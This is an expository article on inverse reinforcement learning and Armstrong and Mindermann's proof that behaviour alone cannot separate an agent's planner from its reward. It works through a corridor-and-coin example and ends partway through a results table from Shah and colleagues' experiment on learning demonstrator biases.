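# Reward access and the no-free-lunch result on separating planner from reward

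## Policies, planners and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and tries to work out which rewards would explain its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who does not know how rational the agent is cannot determine its rewards from behaviour alone. They describe this as a No Free Lunch result, a name for theorems showing that no method of inference or search can do well without prior assumptions.

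A reinforcement learner seems better placed than an observer who has to guess rewards from behaviour, because it receives them. The people who train it also seem better placed, since they often wrote the reward themselves. How useful this access is depends on a few distinctions that everyday words such as "goal" and "skill" tend to obscure.

### A robot, a corridor and a coin

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A robot starts in cell 3 and a coin lies in cell 5. At each step the robot moves one cell left or right. A move into an end wall leaves it in place. The episode ends when the robot reaches the coin.

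The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In the corridor, it consists of the robot's cell and the coin's cell, so there are 20 states in which the robot has not yet reached the coin. The *actions* are left and right. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Every move in this corridor succeeds, so each probability is 0 or 1. If the robot's wheels could slip, some probabilities would be between 0 and 1. The *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and higher numbers are better. Here, the step onto the coin has a reward of 10 and every other step has a reward of 0.

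Adding a discount rate and a rule for where episodes start gives a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treat this as a requirement on the state more than on the world, so the state must include anything from the past that affects the future.

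The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^(k−1) of its face value, and the *return* is the sum of all rewards after this reduction:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from cell 3 to the coin receives 0 and then 10, for a return of 9. A robot that first steps left receives its 10 on the fourth step, for a return of 7.29. Without discounting, both walks would return 10, so the reward would not favour the shorter one. Sutton and Barto set a version of this problem as an exercise, in which a maze-running robot earns +1 for escaping, no matter how long it takes, and shows no improvement.

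A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action if the agent acts partly at random. "Always go right" and "go towards the coin" are both policies for the corridor. With two choices in each of 20 states, there are 2²⁰ policies without randomness, a little over a million. Each of them gives an action even for states where the coin is not in cell 5, whether or not the robot ever encounters those states. An *optimal* policy takes, in every state, an action that leads to the highest expected return.

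The definition of a reward function varies between papers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Averaging over the possible next states gives a reward that depends only on the current state and action. This average is only right for one transition function, so a robot that moves to a more slippery floor needs a new average.

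### From reward to behaviour, and back

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy. As Sutton and Barto explain in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, the learner isn't told which actions are correct and has to discover by trying them which bring the most reward, including reward that arrives many steps later. When low reward follows an action, the learning algorithm may change the policy so that it selects a different action in that situation. The learner doesn't need a formula for the reward function. It may receive only the function's value at each step it takes, so a robot that has never touched the coin has received only zeros.

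Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Andrew Ng and Russell then treated it mathematically in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), with methods for when the observer has the whole policy and for the more realistic case of a finite set of recorded episodes.

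Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally and still found a large set of reward functions that fit the same policy. For example, raising the coin's value from 10 to 20 doesn't change the best route, and setting every reward to zero makes all policies optimal, including the observed one. They proposed a heuristic that favors reward functions under which the observed policy performs much better than the alternatives.

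How much this matters depends on the use. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a skilled driver can accept a wrong reward function if the copy drives well. But if the aim is to find out what a person wants, the inferred reward has to match the person's intentions as closely as possible, as Skalse and Abate point out.

People are not optimal, either. They forget, misjudge and give in to temptation, so the observer needs some account of how an agent's reward turns into what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann put all of that into one object, the *planner*. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. An agent with planner p and reward function R follows the policy π for which

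p(R) = π.

The planner captures all of the agent's rationality, skill and bias, and the reward function represents the agent's goals. The definition doesn't require the planner to plan in the ordinary sense, so a table that lists a policy for each reward function would qualify.

Skalse and Abate call the same kind of function a "behavioural model", and they name three that most of the literature uses. The first returns an optimal policy. The second, Boltzmann rationality, is a noisy form of optimality in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. For the robot in cell 3, Q is 9 for right and 7.29 for left, so it goes right about 85% of the time at β = 1 and about 54% at β = 0.1. The third, maximal causal entropy, picks the policy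 that maximises return plus a bonus for randomness. Skalse and Abate motivate it with a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because someone who makes mistakes might miss a connection and ruin the plan.

Armstrong and Mindermann stress that human mistakes are often systematic rather than random, and a planner can represent systematic mistakes too. Suppose the robot is shortsighted and counts only the next reward. With the coin in cell 5, it steps right from cell 4. From cell 3, neither move earns an immediate reward, so it has no basis for choosing. Since a planner has to return one policy, it needs a rule for such ties, and so does an optimal planner whenever several policies are equally good. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate assign each reward function a set of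 acceptable policies, then allow any function that picks one policy from each set. This doesn't affect the argument here, but it means that a planner reflects some arbitrary choices as well as the agent's abilities.

If a pair (p, R) yields a given policy, it is *compatible* with that policy and is called a *decomposition* of it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore take the reward out of the Markov decision process, leaving only states, actions, transitions and a starting state, and treat the reward as part of the agent. They also restrict rewards to the range from −1 to 1. The coin's reward fits this range after division by ten, which doesn't change which policy is optimal.

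A planner has an output for every reward function, not only the agent's own. It therefore determines what the same agent would do if it had a different goal, such as avoiding the coin or spending time in cell 1. Someone watching the robot's behaviour sees the planner's output for only one reward function.

### When learning stops

The *training distribution* is the range of situations a learner practises on, together with how often each occurs. *Deployment* is the use of the agent after training, and it may bring situations that training did not include. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk et al., 2021) formalises the difference with a "context", a setting that stays constant within an episode but may change between episodes. In the corridor, the context is the coin's cell. If training always places the coin in cell 5, the robot can meet only 4 of its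 20 states before deployment.

Their main illustration is Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, where the usual procedure is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full range. The corridor example is based on one of these games, CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered CoinRun so that the coin, worth 10, was always at the right-hand end during training and in a random accessible place at test time. Such differences between training and later conditions are also common outside games. A self-driving car may train only in certain cities or weather and then have to drive in others.

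Many modern agents store their policy in a neural network, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Learning changes the weights in response to reward. Once learning stops, the weights stay fixed and the same input always produces the same probabilities over actions, which is what makes the network a policy. Deleting the code that computes the reward function would then not change how the robot walks, unless past rewards are among the network's inputs.

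A fixed policy can still look as if it were learning. A network with memory can respond to everything that has happened so far in the episode, so it can adapt to an unfamiliar level while playing it, even though the rule that maps histories to actions stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann's definitions allow for this case, because the state can include the whole history.

Developers also have practical reasons to stop the learning. Kirk and colleagues note that checking a model for safety is expensive, and that each update would probably require checking it again. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for language models, where the benchmark report, the adversarial testing and any external sign-off all refer to the exact numbers in the released file. That paper is an attempt to let a released model keep learning. If a system keeps learning, "its policy" has to mean its policy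 at a particular moment.

### Observer, learner and developer

Three parties have an interest in an agent's reward, and they do not start with the same information.

The *observer* sees an agent's behaviour and tries to infer its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows the agent's entire policy, including what the agent would do in states it never visits. Such an observer can already predict every action, so any remaining difficulty in inferring the reward doesn't come from a lack of data.

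The *learner* receives reward values and must find a good policy. It does not have to explain anyone's behaviour, but it does have to try unfamiliar actions at the risk of losing reward and work out which of many earlier steps led to a later success. Sutton and Barto remark that an agent may know everything about how its environment works and still find the task hard, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

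The *developer* knows the training reward, meaning the reward values that the learner received, and has the finished agent, but wants to know what that agent pursues. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) draws part of this distinction between developer and agent by separating a designer, who has the preferences, from an agent that receives a signal meant to reflect them. The designer may also observe things that the agent cannot. The paper is about whether a reward signal can express the designer's goal, while the developer's question arises after training, when there is a policy to explain.

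Sutton and Barto write in their textbook that the reward signal defines the goal and that the agent always learns to maximise its reward. This is true by definition of the problem that the learner faces, but whether the trained network pursues that reward is an empirical question, which the textbook wording makes easy to miss. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward that the agent trained on, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward that it appears to optimise in a new environment. Here, the plainer term *learned objective* means what the trained agent pursues, and *competence* means everything else that shapes its success, such as its beliefs about the environment, its search and its skills.

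The developer is partly in the observer's position, since both have a policy and want to know the reward behind it. But the developer also knows which reward shaped the policy, can run the agent in any situation they can build, and can inspect the network's internals. Whether access to reward avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result may therefore differ for the observer, the learner and the developer.

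## Why behaviour alone cannot separate planner from reward

The proof assumes that the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π but cannot see the agent's reward function R. The observer also makes no assumptions about the planner p, so any planner is allowed. This leaves one equation, p(R) = π, with two unknowns.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove, as their Theorem 1, that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. A planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives satisfies this. The theorem also includes the claim that if a planner can return π, then some reward function makes it return π, which is true by definition.

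So the behaviour excludes no reward function at all, and it excludes only those planners that never return π. An observer who works with probabilities is no better off. To judge how well a reward function explains the policy, they would have to average over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

and the sum has no value until they decide how probable each planner was beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that what ought to be never follows from what is without an extra assumption. They add that whatever policy a would-be helper adopts, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible.

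### One policy, five explanations

Suppose the corridor is shortened to three cells, the robot starts in the middle one, and the episode ends after one move. The coin is at either the left or the right end, so there are two states. The robot steps right in both.

One natural explanation is that the robot's goal is to reach the coin, but it cannot see to its left. Let R_coin be the reward function that gives 1 for stepping onto the coin and 0 for stepping away from it. Let p_blind be a planner that chooses the action with the higher reward when the coin is on the right, and steps right by default when the coin is on the left. This pair is compatible with the policy.

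Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs that trivially fit any policy, which they call degenerate. The *indifferent* planner, p_π, returns π for every reward function, and they pair it with a reward of zero everywhere. The *greedy* planner, p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They pair it with R_π, which gives 1 to the action that π takes in each state and 0 to any other action. The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and they pair it with −R_π.

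The anti-greedy pair is a case of a more general trick. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of its reward function and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), because

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Here are all five pairs for the robot. Each reward column gives the reward for stepping left, then for stepping right.

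| Pair | Coin on the left | Coin on the right | How the planner chooses | Resulting actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p_blind, R_coin) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | higher reward if the coin is on the right, otherwise right | right, right |
| (p_π, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | right, whatever the reward | right, right |
| (p_g, R_π) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | highest reward | right, right |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | lowest reward | right, right |
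| (−p_blind, −R_coin) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | lower reward if the coin is on the right, otherwise right | right, right |

In the last explanation, the robot hates coins. When it sees a coin, it mistakenly moves straight onto it, and when the coin is on its left, it avoids the coin by luck. Someone who wanted to help the robot would bring it coins if the first explanation is right, and take them away if the last one is.

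In an example this small, the greedy pair looks like an ordinary preference for the right-hand side. For a person, R_π would list everything they would do in every situation and assign each action a reward of 1. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the agent never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that every action is a mistake. Only the two pairs with a half-blind planner imply that the agent makes mistakes in some situations and not in others, and each implies mistakes where the other implies none.

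### Why accurate prediction does not help

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described the problem earlier in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The easy version gives the observer unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

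Christiano calls the model of a person's mistakes "the main affair" because a machine needs it to do better than that person. A perfectly accurate model of the person only lets the machine imitate them. That model of mistakes determines which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. But the usual training method rewards accurate predictions, so it cannot distinguish the five accounts of the robot, which all predict its actions perfectly.

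Real data may even favour the wrong account of what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the plan works could bring its accuracy below 99%.

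Christiano accepts that simple models of human error have been good enough in narrow domains where people behave more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks that cognitive science might never produce an adequate model of these errors, and might instead show that the question is not well defined.

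### Why simplicity does not help either

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule, Occam's razor, is the standard way around no-free-lunch theorems, but Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to arguing that it fails here.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with a policy π if applying p to R produces π. A very short program can apply p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Very short programs can also turn π into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the program wraps π in a function that discards its input and attaches a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, it defines a reward that runs π and checks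 whether the action matches. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the lowest complexity any compatible pair can have.

How short these programs are depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which a single character stands for the pair that a sensible person would choose, and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann address this by defining a *c-reasonable* language, in which converting any planner-reward pair into one of the three degenerate pairs for its policy, or into its own negative, raises the complexity by at most c bits. They call a language reasonable, without the c, if c is small enough to seem intuitively acceptable.

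Two results follow almost at once. Proposition 7 is that, in a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. To prove it, let (p, R) be the simplest compatible pair and convert it. The conversion adds at most c bits, so

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

and the same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Proposition 8 is that any compatible pair (p, R) and its negative (−p, −R) differ in complexity by at most c. Going from one to the other adds at most c bits, and so does coming back, because negating twice restores the original.

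Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent pair still counts as simple, because it takes barely longer to run than π. The greedy planner would ordinarily run π once for every possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a version that detects this kind of reward program and runs π only once. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the greedy pair, whose planner is about as simple as planners get. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures that use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

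The argument still has a gap, because a pair within c bits of the simplest can have far less prior weight. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so a difference of 100 bits is a factor of about 10³⁰. Proposition 7 would hold even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, and in that case Occam's razor would find it.

To close the gap, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable planner-reward pair for a human policy is not close to the minimum complexity (Conjecture 9). They argue for this but do not prove it. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and they point out that anyone who could define that formally would probably have solved the whole problem.

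Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that a reasonable planner-reward pair must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of that effect, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and do the same for hundreds of other biases. The pair is therefore complex, but a human policy is extremely complex too, so the question, as they recognise, is whether the pair needs information that the policy lacks.

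"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that choosing one planner-reward pair adds information about who is judging, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what is rational. American and Indian subjects explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In studies of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The paper also argues that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour for a very long time without finding one, which it calls indicative but not a proof.

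These arguments make the conjecture plausible but don't settle it. If human brains contain something like a separate reward and planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might well use both, and the reasonable pair would then need few or no extra bits. If brains are not organised that way, the shortest program may contain no reward at all. Which is true is an empirical question about brains. Even if brains do contain both, Proposition 8 still applies, so the descriptions of what a person wants and of the exact opposite could differ in length by no more than the few bits needed to write two minus signs.

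In the published NeurIPS 2018 reviews of the paper, one reviewer made a similar complaint about the submitted draft, writing that the constant could be large and that the assumption about complexity needed support. The reviewer found the authors' explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the score, but still thought that the no-free-lunch theorem added little to earlier work and that the argument about simplicity was the real contribution.

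### What remains uncertain when the planner is known

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning fixes the planner in advance, which leaves a much milder ambiguity about the reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the remaining ambiguity by listing the changes to a reward function that do not change the given planner's policy.

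The simplest such change is to the reward's scale. It makes no difference to an optimal agent, but a Boltzmann-rational agent makes fewer errors as the reward is scaled up. In the five-cell corridor with β = 1, doubling the coin's value to 20 raises the robot's chance of going right from cell 3 from about 85% to about 97%. An observer who knows β can therefore work out the scale, but one who doesn't can't separate the reward's scale from the planner's β, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged.

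*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a score, and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent now receives a bonus for moving to states with higher scores and a penalty for moving to states with lower ones. Along any path, the intermediate scores cancel because each is added once and subtracted once with the same discount. If the score is zero where the episode ends, every path from s loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the paths stays the same.

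For example, suppose each cell's score is its number, except for cell 5, which holds the coin and scores 0. With γ = 0.9, the robot that walks straight from cell 3 to the coin now receives 0.6 and then 6, for a return of 6. The robot that steps left first receives −1.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 6, for a return of 4.29. The original returns were 9 and 7.29, so both fell by 3, the score of the starting cell.

Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result to all the reward changes that preserve that set in a given task. These include more than potential shaping, because an optimal policy shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are. For Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy planners, Skalse and Abate find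 that only two kinds of reward change leave the policy the same: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible next states without changing its expected value.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a recent statement of the theorem for an agent that maximises return plus a bonus for randomness. The environment and discount rate are known, and rewards depend on the state and action. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ then produce the same policy if and only if there is a function Φ such that, for every state and action,

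R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where E is the average over possible next states. (Kang writes the right-hand side with the opposite sign, which makes no difference because Φ can be any bounded function.) One direction is easy to see. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and this agent's choices depend only on the differences between those values. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of consumer and business decisions, and to later work in machine learning.

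*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions. It also covers an observer who sees only what the agent does in the situations it reaches, and so cannot detect changes to the reward in situations that never arise.

Economists remove the remaining freedom by fixing the reward of one action in every state. For instance, in a standard model of when to replace a bus engine, the analyst specifies the cost of replacement and infers the rest. Seeing the same agent in several environments can also help, because a change to the reward that has no effect in one environment may alter behaviour in another. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity need not shrink with more environments, because a planner that can be anything can also do anything in the new ones. Their ambiguity is also far more dangerous, because a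 machine that optimises −R does as badly as it can, whereas one that optimises a potential-shaped version of the right reward in the same environment behaves correctly.

Assuming a particular planner only helps if it is roughly the right one. Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer watching a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. They tested two versions of the observer on the same behaviour. The first assumed that she was optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she finally did the work, it attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. The second allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never became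 confident that she didn't care.

### Objections

An obvious complaint about Theorem 1 is that it allows absurd planners. Nobody believes that people are indifferent to everything or reliably do the opposite of what they want. When Armstrong presented the argument on an online forum in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, readers proposed ways to exclude some planners and rewards. One suggested requiring that the behaviour serve the reward much better than random actions would, and that the planner be quick to compute. Another pointed out that a single choice, such as using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing oneself, is enough to rule out the more perverse reward functions.

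Armstrong agreed that it is easy to reject any particular reward function, but answered that many wrong ones would remain, and that anyone who added enough constraints to eliminate them all would have specified the right one by hand. The reader who had raised the kitchen knife example was not persuaded, and thought a few simple constraints might be good enough in practice.

The three-cell robot shows how such a constraint can go wrong. If the coin is on the left as often as on the right, a robot that always steps right gets it half the time, the same as one that moves at random. Requiring behaviour to beat chance would therefore rule out the explanation that the robot is a half-blind coin-seeker and keep the explanation that it likes going right, even if the first were true.

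The ambiguity remains even when the candidate planners are plausible. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. At least three accounts fit this behaviour, and each would be a sensible description of some person. Perhaps the agent wanted the first button and the switch overrides its will. Perhaps it wanted the second all along and the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys.

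So the objection works against anyone who takes the theorem as a reason to give up on inferring preferences. Armstrong doesn't, and he told the same readers that he was trying to make the method work. But a rule that excludes absurd planners is an assumption about how agents relate to their goals, and it has to come from something other than the agent's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's aims all the time, mostly with success. But their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree about what someone wants, and about when that person is being irrational, must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Such assumptions may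 seem too obvious to mention, but that doesn't make them easy to program, just as social skills are very hard to program even though they come easily to most people.

This reply explains how people can agree, but it doesn't show that they are right, since observers who share a mistaken assumption will also agree. The observer also can't settle the matter by asking the agent what it wants, because the agent's policy already includes how it would answer any question. The observer still has to decide whether those answers are honest and well informed.

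The dependence on a programming language is a real weakness in the argument about simplicity, though not in Theorem 1, which doesn't involve languages. Nobody has an agreed definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann give no numerical limit for c. But this does little to defend Occam's razor. An observer who picks a language because it makes the sensible pair short must already have an idea of which pair is sensible, so the choice of language becomes another normative assumption.

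Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions, combined with enough data, would be enough to infer the rest. They sketch one possible source of these assumptions, the agent's internal algorithm, with the example of a poker player whose actions alone don't reveal her motives.

Unlike the observer, a reinforcement learner receives reward values, so the reward it has to maximise is not hidden from it. This changes one of the three premises but does not restrict the planner.

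## What knowing the reward settles

A reinforcement learner receives reward values and has to find a policy, so Theorem 1's premise of a hidden reward is false of it.

### Learning from reward values

Q-learning, a standard method, shows how little a learner has to infer. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action a in each state s. When it takes that action, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates the estimate:

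Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In the five-cell corridor, with the coin in cell 5, let γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every estimate start at 0. When the robot first steps from cell 4 onto the coin, its estimate for that step rises to 5. The next time it steps from cell 3 to cell 4, its estimate for that step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, even though it earned no reward there. With repetition, the two estimates approach the correct values, 10 and 9.

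*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, cites a 1994 proof by Tsitsiklis that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1. The proof requires the step size to shrink slowly enough and the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. An agent with correct estimates can act optimally by picking the action with the highest estimate. This procedure doesn't split a policy into a planner and a reward, and it requires no assumptions about anyone's rationality.

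No real agent can try everything infinitely often, so it has to extend what it has learned to situations it has not met. The corridor has 20 states and two actions, which makes 40 reward values. Suppose the robot has practised with the coin in every cell except cell 3. It may then have seen 32 of the values, but the other eight could logically be anything. The rule "10 for stepping onto the coin, otherwise 0" fits all 32. So does the same rule with one exception, that the coin is worth −10 in cell 3.

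This is ordinary induction, and a simplicity prior helps by giving less weight to the exception, which takes extra bits to describe. If the learner still gets it wrong, stepping onto a coin in cell 3 will correct it. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof has neither remedy, because the degenerate pairs are simple and predict every action correctly.

Simplicity doesn't guarantee a correct extension. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on many simulated robot-arm tasks in which some states carried reward labels. The network then predicted the rewards in a new task from demonstrations of it. They trained a policy on the predicted rewards and scored how close it kept an object to its goal, where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal itself. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states in each, the policy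 scored 0.78, compared with 0.90 for a policy trained on the true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, it scored 0.02. When the labels missed regions that the policy later explored, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the policy exploited these errors. These failures are serious, but more labels can repair them because they come from gaps in coverage.

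### Studying the planner when the reward is known

A scientist or developer who knows an agent's reward may want to work out its planner. Knowing the reward R and the policy π is not enough to determine the planner p, because the equation p(R) = π gives the planner's output for only one reward function.

Knowing that the three-cell robot's reward is R_coin rules out three of the five planners that fit its behaviour of stepping right wherever the coin is. The greedy planner would step left to reach a coin on the left, and the two negated planners would step away from a coin on the right. So knowing the reward lets us tell a goal from its opposite, which neither behaviour nor simplicity let us do. The half-blind planner still fits, but so does the indifferent planner, which steps right whatever its reward.

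A second task can distinguish these two planners. If the robot's known goal is to avoid coins, the half-blind planner steps left when the coin is on the right, and the indifferent planner still steps right. But other planners agree with the half-blind one on both tasks and differ from it on a third. There are four possible policies in the three-cell corridor. If the robot might have any of ten reward functions, a planner assigns one of these policies to each, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible planners. Knowing the policy for one reward function leaves 262,144 planners. Knowing it for nine leaves four, one for each possible policy for the tenth.

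To predict the tenth policy, the scientist has to assume that the agent plans the same way in every task. If the scientist can set the agent's reward at will, this is ordinary induction again. Like the coin worth −10 in cell 3, a planner that is half-blind in nine tasks and does something unrelated in the tenth takes longer to describe, and one more test would expose it. But people usually study a planner to infer an *unknown* reward in the next task, and if the agent plans differently there, its behaviour will look like the pursuit of a different reward.

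Economists have the same problem even when they assume that people act optimally apart from random noise, because people may have false beliefs about what their actions will do. For S states and A actions, Rawat and Rust count 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A unknown numbers in such a model. The three terms count the discount rate, the rewards and the beliefs, in that order. A policy provides only S(A − 1) known values. The five-cell corridor has 821 unknowns and 20 known values, and knowing the reward still leaves 801 unknowns.

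Their example of a known reward is Anderson and colleagues' 2025 study of professional tennis players. It assumed that a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and used the direction of serves to infer what servers believed about their chances. The known reward wasn't enough to infer these beliefs, so the study also restricted the form they could take.

A correct model of the planner can help a good deal in inferring the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrational behaviour in small random environments. For seven of them, some degree of irrationality made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if the observer used the right planner. In their example, a rational driver changes lanes in the same way whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake and so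 reveals the preference. But wrongly modelling an irrational person as rational apart from noise sometimes gave worse estimates than ignoring their behaviour altogether.

### An experiment with known rewards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn a demonstrator's planner from data and then use it to infer rewards. They first assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments (Assumption 1). This can't rule out the negated pair (−p, −R), which is just as consistent across environments, so they also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal (Assumption 2a) or that the demonstrator's reward is known for some tasks (Assumption 2b).

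The demonstrators were simulated agents on randomly generated 14×14 grids, in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. Two more gave too much weight to immediate rewards: a "naive" one that walked into temptation, and a "sophisticated" one that foresaw it and took a detour. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. Each experiment used 8,000 of a demonstrator's policies.

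Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the usual calculation of each state's value from its neighbours' values. They could hold the rewards fixed and train the network to reproduce the demonstrator's policies, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

Algorithm 1 relies on known rewards. It trains the network on 7,000 policies and their rewards, then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that best explain the other 1,000 policies. Algorithm 2 instead assumes that the demonstrator is near-optimal. It first trains the network to imitate 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent, then uses the network to make a first estimate of the rewards behind the demonstrator's 8,000 policies. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together. A third version makes neither assumption and adjusts the network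 and the rewards together from a random start.

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by giving it to an optimal planner and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the planner collected. They also tested how well each learned pair of planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions on new grids with the same rewards but walls in different places.

| Method | True reward collected, average over demonstrators | True reward collected, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
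|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Algorithm 2 (near-optimality assumed) | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Network that imitates an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Exact optimal planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

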